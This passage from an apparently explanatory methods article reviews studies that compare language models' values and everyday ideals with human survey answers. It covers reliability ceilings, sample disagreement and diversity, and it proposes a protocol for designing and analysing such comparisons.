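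Ye and colleagues compared the two systems by measuring how well each fit the correlations among the scores. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, their five groups reached 0.68, Schwartz's ten values 0.23 and his four broader groups 0.56. Researchers usually want at least 0.9, so none of these fit well. On another measure, which estimates the remaining error, the new system did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz's. The new groups correctly predicted which of two models was safer 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the four broader groups and 74% for the ten values, but the reported margins overlap.

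The comparison also gave the new system an advantage. The researchers had built it from half of the same data, after removing values that did not fit clearly into a group, but they assigned the 123 values to Schwartz's categories only by similarity of meaning.

A more serious doubt is that 19 of the 21 instructions told the model to be an assistant that desires one of Schwartz's values, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules. Much of the variation among the 693 "respondents" therefore came from the instructions, so the five groups may describe how models play roles better than how their own values are organized. The study gives some reason to group values differently for models, but little reason to think that models have values unknown to people.

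Questions about everyday quantities largely avoid this problem. A security score combines several items and means little if a model's answers to them aren't related, whereas an ideal of eight hours of sleep is the answer to a single concrete question. The problem returns only when researchers combine many such answers into a claim about a whole value system.

### People's choices don't follow their ratings closely either

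Supporters of questionnaires can reply that a weak link between ratings and choices is normal in people. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's reported values often differed from their behavior, partly because they wanted to make a good impression and partly because behavior depends on the situation. The correlation of 0.41 among their own participants is consistent with that research. If it doesn't show that people lack values, the models' correlation of 0.32 doesn't show that models lack them.

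Comparing the average profiles of people and models directly strengthens the reply. They correlated at 0.91 for ratings and 0.99 for decisions. If a model copied people's average ratings and decisions, with unrelated errors just large enough to produce these correlations, its own ratings and decisions would correlate at about 0.37 (people's correlation of 0.41 × 0.91 × 0.99). This is close to the observed 0.32. The weak correlation between the models' ratings and decisions therefore needs little explanation beyond their resemblance to people on this test.

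But that resemblance does not show that a model's ratings express values. A model trained on human writing could reproduce the gap between what people say and what they choose. If some options are better advice than others, the test itself may produce the gap in both people and models.

With people, researchers can also check whether those who rate security higher choose it more often. The ten models can't be compared this way because their decisions hardly differ. Researchers could create variation by training copies of one model towards different values, then measure whether ratings and choices change together. If training on choices alone also changed the matching ratings, and did so across several wordings, researchers would have much better reason to treat the ratings as a measure of what guides the model's choices.

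## Which people, and how much they disagree

Training copies of a model towards different values would test the model's side of a comparison, but the human side also needs checking, because it is usually just the mean answer of one sample of people. For the everyday quantities, each mean ideal came from about 25 Mechanical Turk workers, and Sivaprasad and colleagues had only those means to compare with GPT-4's answers.

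### Zero ideals and a few large answers

If nine people answer 0 and one answers 50, the mean is 5, although nobody gave that answer. The *median* (the middle answer when all answers are in order) and the *mode* (the most common answer) are both 0. A model that always gives its most probable answer might output 0 every time. That would match nine out of ten people but differ from the human mean.

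This could explain part of the gap for the 19 categories in which GPT-4, a model of 2023-24, gave an ideal of zero. It easily explains tiny gaps such as the one for parking tickets, but the larger gaps are harder to judge, because many different sets of answers have the same mean. But suppose that each person either answered 0 or gave the amount that people on average consider usual. The means then determine how many people answered 0:

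| Category | People's average | People's mean ideal | Share answering 0 | Median ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told a week | 9.57 | 1.17 | 88% | 0 |
| % who lie on a dating website | 50.56 | 13.40 | 73% | 0 |
| % of high-school students who drink underage | 35.81 | 13.71 | 62% | 0 |
| Times swearing a day | 8.69 | 5.88 | 32% | 8.69 |

On this assumption, GPT-4's answer of zero matches the typical human answer in three of the four categories. Real answers were surely more varied, and if most people had said that about 14% of students should drink underage, the gap between GPT-4 and people would be real. Swearing is stronger evidence that GPT-4 is stricter. The median human answer there could be zero only if fewer than half of the people gave a higher number, and their answers would have to average about 12 or more, well above what people consider usual.

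The same problem can affect ideals above zero. At temperature zero, GPT-4 gave 1 as the ideal number of romantic partners in a lifetime, while people's mean answer was 5.77. If nine out of ten people had answered 1 and the tenth 50, their mean would have been 5.9.

The individual answers from the 2018 study would show how much of the gap this explains, and the medians alone would give a good indication. If the median is zero for most of the 19 categories, GPT-4 mostly gave the same ideal as the typical person, but if the medians are close to the means, GPT-4 was stricter than that person.

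Individual answers would also show whether GPT-4 varied as much as people did. Ten amounts that can't be negative average zero only if all ten are zero. If 62% of people answered 0 about underage drinking, ten people picked at random would all answer 0 less than 1% of the time. A model whose ten answers average zero would therefore match people's median answer without varying as they do.

### How high a correlation can go

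A second sample of 25 people would have produced somewhat different means. *Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. For a column of scores, it can be expressed as the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation between categories that is not random error.

Random errors lower a correlation. If the errors in two columns are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance, but they make both columns more spread out, and r divides by that spread. On average,

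$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two reliabilities and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation without random error. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ can't exceed 1, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the reliabilities. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the model's have 0.8, the ceiling is √0.4, or 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.79.

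The reliability of a difference score can easily be as low as 0.5, even when the score is based on averages over many people. Suppose the averages and the ideals each have a reliability of 0.9, are equally spread out and correlate at 0.8. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share but none of the error, so the differences have a reliability of only 0.5.

The pull score divides one such difference by another, so it may be even less reliable. Sivaprasad and colleagues did not report its reliability. If, hypothetically, it were 0.2 for people and 0.5 for GPT-4, the ceiling would be 0.32. The confidence interval around the correlation of -0.02 reaches up to about 0.31, although it is only rough for pull scores, so it would include an almost perfect true relationship. A correlation near zero therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the ceiling.

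The model's reliability also has to be estimated carefully, because its answers can change with the wording of the prompt, as they did in Tian's study. If the comparison is meant to hold for more than one wording, estimating reliability by repeating a single prompt would make the ceiling on the correlation look much higher than it is.

### One person, half a sample or everyone

To measure the reliability of human means, researchers usually split the participants into two random halves, compute a mean for each category in each half, and correlate the two columns. They repeat this with many random splits and average the results. The correlation between halves, h, is the reliability of a sample half as large, so the full sample does better:

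$$R = \frac{2h}{1 + h}$$

For the pleasantness of Singapore English words, h was 0.92, which gives a full reliability of 0.96. A model free of random error could have a correlation with the human ratings as high as √0.96, or 0.98. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.76 with the better prompt, so noise in the human ratings explains very little of why it fell short of 1.

Researchers also use correlations among people as a benchmark for the model, and the result depends heavily on who is compared with whom. Suppose that 24 people rate many categories, and that the ratings of any two of them correlate at 0.3:

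| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.30 |
| One person with the mean of the other 23 | 0.52 |
| The mean of 12 people with the mean of the other 12 | 0.84 |
| The whole population's mean with the mean of the 24 | 0.95 |

A model that correlates with the 24 people's mean at 0.75 would do better than a typical person but worse than half of the sample taken as a group. Comparing one person with the rest shows whether the model is closer to average opinion than an individual is. This standard is easy to meet when people disagree, as it was for GPT-4.5's estimates of judgments about manners. Comparing halves of the sample shows whether the model could replace a second group of people.

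The mean in the second row must exclude the person being compared, since otherwise their ratings would be partly correlated with themselves. Even the correlation between halves is not an upper limit for a model. Both halves contain random error, so a model that predicted the population's mean exactly would exceed 0.84 without being better than human in any meaningful sense.

None of these checks is possible for the everyday quantities with the published means alone. They require each participant's answers.

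### Five groups of people and 22 models

A large sample makes the mean reliable, but the mean still may not represent anyone's view. If half of a population thinks the ideal amount of coffee is none and the other half thinks it is four cups a day, the mean is two cups. A model that answers two would match the mean without agreeing with anyone, even though an answer of four would agree with half of the population.

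In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with a much more varied population, the roughly 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They used 242 of its questions, on subjects such as religion, politics and the economy, and converted each person's answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. They sorted people with similar scores into five groups and gave the same questions to 106 models.

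For each group and for 22 of the models, the researchers reported the distance from the average of all people. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the ten values. The table shows the five groups and four of the models:

| Group or model | Share of people | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0.171 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 0.316 |
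| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0.322 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 0.499 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 0.691 |
| Hunyuan 7B | | 0.410 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.608 |
| GPT-5 | | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 1.505 |

The researchers concluded that advanced models share a narrow set of idealized values outside the range of human diversity. The distances support part of this. Sixteen of the 22 models are further from the human average than the most distant group is, including all six GPT models. But the other six are closer than that group, among them both Claude models. (The paper also gives the average distance of the closed models as 0.984, whereas its own figures for the individual models average 0.949.)

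A model can be further away than the average member of a group and still be within the human range. The figure of 0.691 is for the average member, so some members must be further out. Zhang and colleagues also found that most models differ more from the closest country than any two countries differ from each other. But averaging thousands of people brings countries close together, and many individuals would probably differ that much too. A better check would be to count how many of the 95,000 people are as far from the average as GPT-5 is, which is feasible because the survey data are public.

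The way the researchers collected the answers could also have created some of the distance. The models answered each question in 625 invented situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. People answered the survey without them. According to the paper, these situations changed the models' answers, especially on power, stimulation and hedonism. In the paper's formulas, people's scores are averages over questions, while the models' scores are sums in which some questions count negatively, so it is unclear whether the scoring was the same.

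The ten scores also may not measure the values they are named after. Five language models assigned the questions to values by majority vote. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to oneself, seems a more natural choice. The same assignments apply to people and models, so they need not favor either, but they make it risky to describe a model as valuing stimulation.

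This distance is the square root of Cronbach and Gleser's index, so it can also be large just because a model's answers are more extreme. The study is good evidence that most of these models answer the survey differently from the average person, but much weaker evidence that their values are unlike any individual person's.

### When people disagree about who is right

Models could also match people well where nearly everyone agrees but poorly where opinion is divided. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person, for instance, could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but had two children to support. To make models less likely to recall the original discussions, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts and kept only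 those it no longer recognized as coming from the forum.

Each dilemma had an average of 32 human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given and compared the shares that were "acceptable". If 60% of the human verdicts and 90% of a model's verdicts are "acceptable", the difference is 0.30. The average difference was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling the verdicts of several models reduced it to 0.22.

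The models were close to people when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were most divided, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the pooled verdicts. Even the best models often gave almost the same verdict every time in these cases.

Two imaginary programs help to interpret these figures. The first always gives the verdict of the human majority, and the second calls every action acceptable half of the time. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of agreement, so the expected differences are easy to estimate from the middle of each level:

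| Share of people in the majority | Always the majority's verdict | Half acceptable, half not |
|---|---|---|
| 50-60% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60-70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 70-80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80-90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90-100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The program with full information about the majority view on every dilemma, the program with no information, and the GPT models all have the same average difference, so the average alone is not evidence of moral knowledge. The GPT models' difference rises as people disagree more, which is informative because the first program's difference also rises, while the second's falls.

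But a single person with a firm opinion would also give the same verdict 32 times, and would match a divided crowd badly. The result is a fair objection to using a model in place of a population, or to using it to estimate how opinion is divided. It doesn't show that few people share the model's verdict on a contested dilemma.

In an earlier version of the study, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) also reported results at temperature zero. The difference was larger there for every model. For GPT-4o mini, for example, it rose from 0.25 to 0.34. So some of the apparent agreement with divided opinion at the higher temperature depended on random variation in the answers.

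The reasons people and models gave for their verdicts showed a similar pattern. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in these reasons into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Comparing only which values were most common would have missed this difference.

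The models gave more varied answers when told to judge by particular sets of values, which the researchers drew from the reasons people had given on each topic. According to the 2025 version, this reduced the average difference from 0.22 to 0.08. The narrow range therefore partly reflects how models answer by default. But the prompts contained information from the people the models were supposed to match, so the improvement doesn't show that models can reproduce the distribution of opinions without that information.

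### Do models vary less than people?

Telling a model to play many different people does not make its answers vary as much as real people's. *AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026) compared GPT-4 and other models with 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States who had rated how close the families in a set of descriptions were to an ideal. Each model answered in the roles of people with the same backgrounds as real participants.

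Both people and the models gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and a higher income. But the models' ratings varied less, with a variance between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. The models also put more weight on harmony and respect than people did, and they did not reproduce the differences between men's and women's ratings. A correlation between mean ratings could still be high, since it requires only that people and models favor the same families on average.

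The low variance is compatible with the studies of words and moral acts, in which models' ratings were often more spread out than people's. Those studies measured the spread between items and used human means, which are less extreme than individual ratings. A model can rate a kind act and a cruel act further apart than people do and still give each act nearly the same rating every time.

Low variation between answers can itself have two causes. A group may give varied answers because its members have different opinions, or because each member is unsure and would answer differently the next time. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separated the two with data from an earlier experiment, in which people had chosen the color they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Each person had chosen twice per word. If two people's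 choices differ more than one person's two choices do, the people probably have different ideas of the word. The score for each word is

$$d = \frac{|\text{difference within a person} - \text{difference between people}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

with differences measured in units of perceived color. People's average score was 15.82, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 units. The researchers simulated 150 participants with each model, for example by giving it a race, gender, home town, age and job. No model came close to the human score. Raising the temperature helped less than changing the prompt, and even prompts of scrambled, unrelated words added more diversity than the invented people did.

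This distinction also matters for studies of values. Zhang and colleagues compared the spread of one model's answers across invented situations with the spread among people in a country. A small spread within one model is weak evidence about whether different models, or the same model in different roles, would disagree as people do.

Murthy and colleagues tested whether *alignment training*, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or another model prefer, makes models less diverse. They compared five pairs of small open models, each with one aligned and one unaligned model, and found that the aligned models were generally less diverse. In a second test, on questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, a few of the unaligned models reached the human level of diversity, but most models were well below it. The aligned models again tended to be less diverse.

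In the color test, however, alignment lowered the score by only about half a point, where people scored 15.82. Most of the gap between models and people was present without alignment training, so the training explains at most a small part of it in that test. All the models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models are thought to have, and one of the unaligned models had not been trained to follow instructions. It is still unknown whether the effect is larger in the models people actually consult about how to live.

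## How to design and read a comparison of model and human values

Repeating the everyday-quantities comparison with current models would be fairly cheap. A hundred categories, two questions about each, four wordings and five runs would require 4,000 calls to each model, and a few hundred participants could supply the human answers. The decisions researchers make before collecting any answers mostly determine what the result can show.

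### Decide what the claim is about

*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), which offers guidance to political and social scientists, recommends that researchers state early in a paper what they want to draw conclusions about. For television there are at least five possibilities, and each needs its own question:

| The claim concerns | Question |
|---|---|
| What is usual | How many hours of television does an adult in the United States watch on an average day? |
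| The ideal | How many hours a day would be best? |
| Direction | Would it be better if adults watched more, less or the same amount? |
| Strength of preference | How good or bad would it be if adults watched a tenth more, from -4 to 4? |
| First answer | What is the first number of hours that comes to mind? |

Even for a claim about ideals, researchers also need the averages, because they must compare the two to tell whether respondents think more or less of something would be better. Asking respondents this directly provides a check, since someone who says that less television would be better should also give an ideal below the average.

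First answers are the weakest basis for a claim about values, especially if researchers can't switch off a model's reasoning. The pull score shouldn't be the main measure either. In the main test by Sivaprasad and colleagues, GPT-4's average was 12.02 car washes a year, its ideal was 12.00 and its sample was 3.34, which gives a pull score of 434.

### Choose the categories by a rule

Researchers who pick categories by hand tend to pick those that suit their theory. They can avoid this by using a rule to choose categories, such as taking every activity in a national time-use survey for which an amount per day or week makes sense.

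Researchers should then balance the list. They can ask a separate group of people whether more or less of each candidate category would be better, then draw equal numbers from both sides. Otherwise, a program that always answers "less" could match people on most categories. The balanced list no longer represents daily life, though, and the contrast between good and bad things can inflate a correlation, so researchers should also report the correlation within each half.

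Units need as much care. GPT-4 put the average at 4.57 servings of carbohydrates a day and the ideal at 139.5, which makes sense only if the second number is in grams. People seem to have had trouble with the same item, since their average was 62.43 servings. A question such as "how many slices of bread" would be less confusing.

The human answers from 2018 are online, and models may have been trained on them, so at least half of the categories should be new, such as minutes a week spent looking for a parking space. Researchers should keep the new categories unpublished until they have tested every model. They should also collect new human answers for the old categories. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends checking models against contemporary human data on topics where attitudes change, and the ideal amount of time to spend on social media may well be one.

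### How many categories and people

Suppose that the true correlation is 0.3 and researchers want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant one. The number of categories they need is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{atanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3, \qquad \operatorname{atanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

After the transformation on the right, the correlation's random error is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the correlation. For r = 0.3, the transformed value is 0.3095, so n is ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.3095)² + 3, or about 85. A rank correlation has slightly more random error, so it needs an n of about 90.

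With the 36 categories of the GPT-4 study, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 is only about 43%. Noisy scores reduce that chance further by lowering the correlation a study can expect to observe. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the model's 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 has an expected observed value of 0.19, which takes about 216 categories to detect. Even with perfectly reliable scores, an observed correlation of 0.3 from 85 categories has a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.48. Eighty-five categories is therefore a minimum for telling a weak relationship from none, and too few for telling a weak relationship from a moderate one.

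The number of people depends on how much they disagree. If one person's ratings have a reliability of $r_1$, the mean of k people has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual raters had reliabilities ($r_1$) of about 0.49 to 0.55. By this formula, the combined reliability of ten such raters is just over 0.9. But if people agree so little about ideals that $r_1$ is 0.2, reaching 0.9 takes 36 people per category. A small pilot study would give an estimate of $r_1$.

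### Ask people and models the same questions

People and models should get questions with the same wording, units, country and year. Each question should go to the model in a separate call, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. People have to answer many questions in one sitting, so they should see the categories in random order.

Every question should have at least four paraphrases. In Tian's audit of how models rate humans and AI systems, results were much less consistent across different wordings than across repeats of the same wording. Each participant should get one paraphrase at random, because otherwise a wording effect could look like a difference between people and models.

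Researchers should record every refusal and unusable answer, with its cause. Tian excluded two reasoning models from the main analysis because they used up the 12-token limit before answering. All 1,024 responses from one of them were empty. Researchers should also save their logs. Tian first reported the limit as 40 tokens and corrected this after checking the saved log. Outright refusals may be rare in newer models. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of how people and models rate comments for hate speech, GPT-5.4 refused none of 5,990 comments and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 44. Even rare refusals can distort a comparison if they cluster in categories such as cheating or underage drinking.

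When an answer gives the same value for the average and the ideal, researchers should count it as a third direction, alongside "higher" and "lower", rather than exclude it, because "no change" is also an opinion. In their larger test of 500 concepts, Sivaprasad and colleagues lost ten concepts to failed prompts and left out another 46 because the two values were the same.

The answers also need a validity check before they are compared with people's. A respondent who understands the task gives large numbers for calories and small ones for cups of coffee, so first answers should be higher for categories with higher averages. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the published first answers and averages is about 0.97 for people, but about 0.06 for GPT-4 in the main test at temperature 0.8. GPT-4's mean first answer was between 2 and 6 for 32 of the 36 categories, including 3.70 for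 calories a day. A rule set in advance, such as a minimum correlation of 0.8, would have excluded these answers.

The same rule is less suitable for ideals, because a respondent may sincerely give zero for many bad things. Researchers can instead ask about opposites. For example, a respondent's ideal hours asleep and awake each day should add up to 24.

### What repeated runs stand for

Ten runs of one prompt show how much a model's answer varies by chance, and their mean is more precise than a single answer. But the runs can't be treated as answers from ten people, and they don't show how the answer would change with another wording or another model.

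Ye and colleagues distinguish between treating a model as one individual and treating it as a population. In the first case, researchers use the model's default settings and check whether its answers stay stable when the wording changes. In the second, they tell it to play many different people, which measures the range of people it can imitate. The first approach is the right one for testing whether a model shares people's values.

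A claim about models in general requires testing many models, and the number of models limits its precision. Tian collected thousands of responses but based the statistical tests on seven values, one for each model. Different models are also not fully independent. In *Rating the Raters*, nine models agreed with one another more about whether a comment was hate speech (agreement coefficient 0.86) than people did (0.66), so a ninth model probably adds less new information than a ninth person.

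At least one of the models should have public weights, because companies withdraw models. The service that Tian used retired all seven models between July and August 2026, before the reviews of the paper arrived. Tian could download the same models and run them elsewhere, and the new differences for the eight attributes correlated at 0.98 with the original ones.

### Fix the analysis in advance

Researchers should register the analysis before they collect answers, because with several measures, wordings and models, some combination will probably give whatever result they hope for. The main score should not depend on units and should still work when the ideal is zero. One that meets both conditions is

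$$y = \frac{I - A}{I + A}$$

where A and I are the respondent's average and ideal. This *change score* is 0 if the respondent wants no change, -1 if the ideal is zero, and close to 1 if the ideal is many times the average. For people, it is -0.35 for television and 0.08 for sleep. Percentages need a fixed framing, since people's score for the share of students who drink underage is -0.45, but for the share who don't drink it would be 0.15.

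The results should then follow a fixed order, starting with how often the model's and people's values match in direction. This percentage should appear with kappa, because on its own it can overstate agreement. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), two older models gave the same ratings as people 79% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 to 0.44.

The rank correlation of the change scores comes next, followed by a measure of agreement in level, such as Lin's coefficient. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a similar measure, an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, and reports that people and models agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5, so the choice of scale can affect this result too. Measures of association are usually higher than measures of agreement. In the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in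 Essay Scoring* (2025) reviews, correlations tended to be slightly higher than weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones.

The published means from the GPT-4 study allow a trial of these measures. The tables give both sides' averages and ideals for 35 categories:

| Measure | GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|
| Matching directions | 30 of 35 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 |
| Rank correlation of change scores | 0.76 |
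| Lin's coefficient of change scores | 0.64 |
| Mean difference in change scores | -0.14 |

The correlation of -0.02 uses these same answers, except for the first answers, which the change score leaves out. GPT-4's ideals mostly differed from its averages in the same direction as people's did. GPT-4 also ranked the categories in a similar order and was stricter. Two of the five mismatches in direction, car washes and miles walked, arise because GPT-4's ideal was very slightly below its average. A third is the carbohydrate question, where the units were confused. The trial is limited because GPT-4 is a model from 2023-24 and the human averages and ideals come from different people.

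Every measure needs an interval, which researchers can get by resampling categories. With 100 categories, a computer draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling a model's runs instead would give a much narrower interval, but it would ignore how the result could change with a different list of categories. For the 35 categories above, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.87 around 0.76.

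Finally, the human benchmark must be calculated in the same way as the model's score. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a model's correlation with the mean of 16 experts to the correlation between pairs of experts, which was 0.158. This comparison favors the model. If all pairs of experts correlated at 0.158, one expert would correlate with the mean of the other 15 at about 0.34, so the model should have to beat 0.34.

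### A statistical model that uses every answer

Means discard the differences between respondents. A *multilevel model*, which estimates several sources of variation at once, can use each answer separately:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu_g + b_{ig} + p_j + w_{ik} + e_{ijk}$$

- $y_{ijk}$ is the change score of respondent j for category i under wording k.
- $\mu_g$ is the mean score of the respondent's group g, which is either people or language models.
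- $b_{ig}$ is how far category i lies above or below that group's mean.
- $p_j$ is the respondent's tendency to want more or less of everything.
- $w_{ik}$ is the effect of wording k on category i.
- $e_{ijk}$ is what remains, including chance and the respondent's particular opinion about the category.

The statistical model treats categories, respondents and wordings as *random effects*, meaning that it assumes they are drawn from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. The conclusions can therefore extend to similar categories and respondents.

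The most useful result is the correlation between $b_{ig}$ for people and $b_{ig}$ for language models. It estimates how similarly the two groups order the categories after random error is removed, so it needs no separate correction for reliability. Comparing $\mu_g$ between the groups shows which one wants more change overall, and comparing the spread of $b_{ig}$ shows whether one group exaggerates the differences between categories relative to the other.

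Repeated runs of a language model must share one value of $p_j$. If researchers enter ten runs as ten respondents, the runs count as ten separate models and the intervals are too narrow. With only one language model, $p_j$ can't be separated from $\mu_g$, and the result applies to that model alone. If a large share of the ideals are zero, many scores will be -1, which conflicts with the usual version of the method's assumption that errors are normally distributed. In that case, it is better to use the direct ratings from -4 to 4 with a version made for ordered answers.

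*Rating the Raters* uses Rasch measurement, a related method from educational testing, to separate how hateful a comment is from how severe the rater is. Hatefulness scores estimated from people alone and from models alone had a rank correlation of 0.92. Across 34 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with an index of general capability, so a difference in rating level between people and one model may not hold for a more or less capable model.

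### What each pattern of results permits

| Pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Directions match, levels differ | The model and people want change in the same direction but by different amounts. The model's numbers can't replace people's. |
| Ranks match, directions do not | They order the categories alike but put the neutral point in different places. A misread scale could also cause this. |
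| Directions match, ranks do not | They agree on what should increase or decrease, but not on where change matters most. |
| Low correlation, low reliability | None about values. The study needs more answers or clearer questions. |
| Low correlation, high reliability for both | They order these categories differently, at least under these wordings. |
| High correlation for averages, low for ideals | They share beliefs about what is usual, but not about what is best. |
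| High correlation for old categories, low for new ones | The model may have trained on the old answers, or the new list may cover a narrower range. |

The study with 16 experts found a difference in level. On one dimension, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the experts' mean scores, but the model averaged 3.50 and the experts 4.59 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In *CLARA* (2026), a model and human raters scored ten group discussions, and their rank correlation on a dimension called "Context" was 0.26. The human raters also agreed poorly with each other on that dimension. With only ten discussions, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -0.44 to 0.76, so the result is compatible with either a strong relationship or none.

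High reliability makes a low correlation more informative, but it doesn't rule out a misunderstanding. For example, GPT-4o's ratings of Singapore English words came much closer to people's once the prompt named the dialect. Researchers should look at the categories with the largest gaps before attributing a low correlation to a difference in values.

### Where published guidance differs

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent guide, though it concerns ratings of words. It supports several of the steps above, including separate calls, new items and a comparison with the agreement among people. It also includes a test for separate calls. If a model rates the same list in two different orders and the two sets of ratings correlate below about 0.96, the answers probably influence each other.

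But Conde and colleagues want ratings that can replace human ones, so their advice differs. They recommend trying several prompts and keeping the one whose answers best fit human data, adding sample answers to the prompt, and considering further training on human ratings. These steps are sensible for their purpose, but in a study of whether a model shares people's values, they would build the similarity into the method. Their guideline that a correlation below 0.7 makes ratings "of little use" also concerns replacement. A correlation of 0.5 could be too low for that and still be good evidence of partly shared values.

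One recommendation is to use about 1,000 items for validation, far more than 85. This is feasible for single words but difficult for everyday quantities, because those questions are harder to invent and take longer to answer. Another recommendation is to average the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of running the model repeatedly. This works well for a rating from 1 to 5, but less well for a quantity such as calories, which has many possible values and where an answer such as 2,000 may take several tokens.

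*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 details that a study should report, including the exact model version, the settings, the number of runs and the full prompts. Feuerriegel and colleagues asked 68 and then 80 experts what to include, and kept the items that more than two thirds supported. The checklist's template, *GUIDE-LLM*, also covers whether researchers changed their prompts after seeing interim results.

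The checklist does not prescribe how to design a study. It leaves three items optional because they did not reach the required majority: comparison with other models, the reasons for the prompt design, and the risk that test items were in the training data. These should be compulsory in a comparison of values, because each can change the conclusion.

Some earlier recommendations conflict with this protocol more directly. According to the review by Ye and colleagues, Hagendorff and colleagues advised deterministic settings, such as a temperature of zero, and prompts that improve performance. Deterministic settings make a study easier to repeat, but they hide how much the model's answers vary between runs. Feuerriegel and colleagues also note that some newer models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. Prompts that improve performance make sense for a reasoning test with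 correct answers, but a question about the ideal amount of television has no correct answer, so a prompt can only "improve" the result by moving it towards what the researchers expect.
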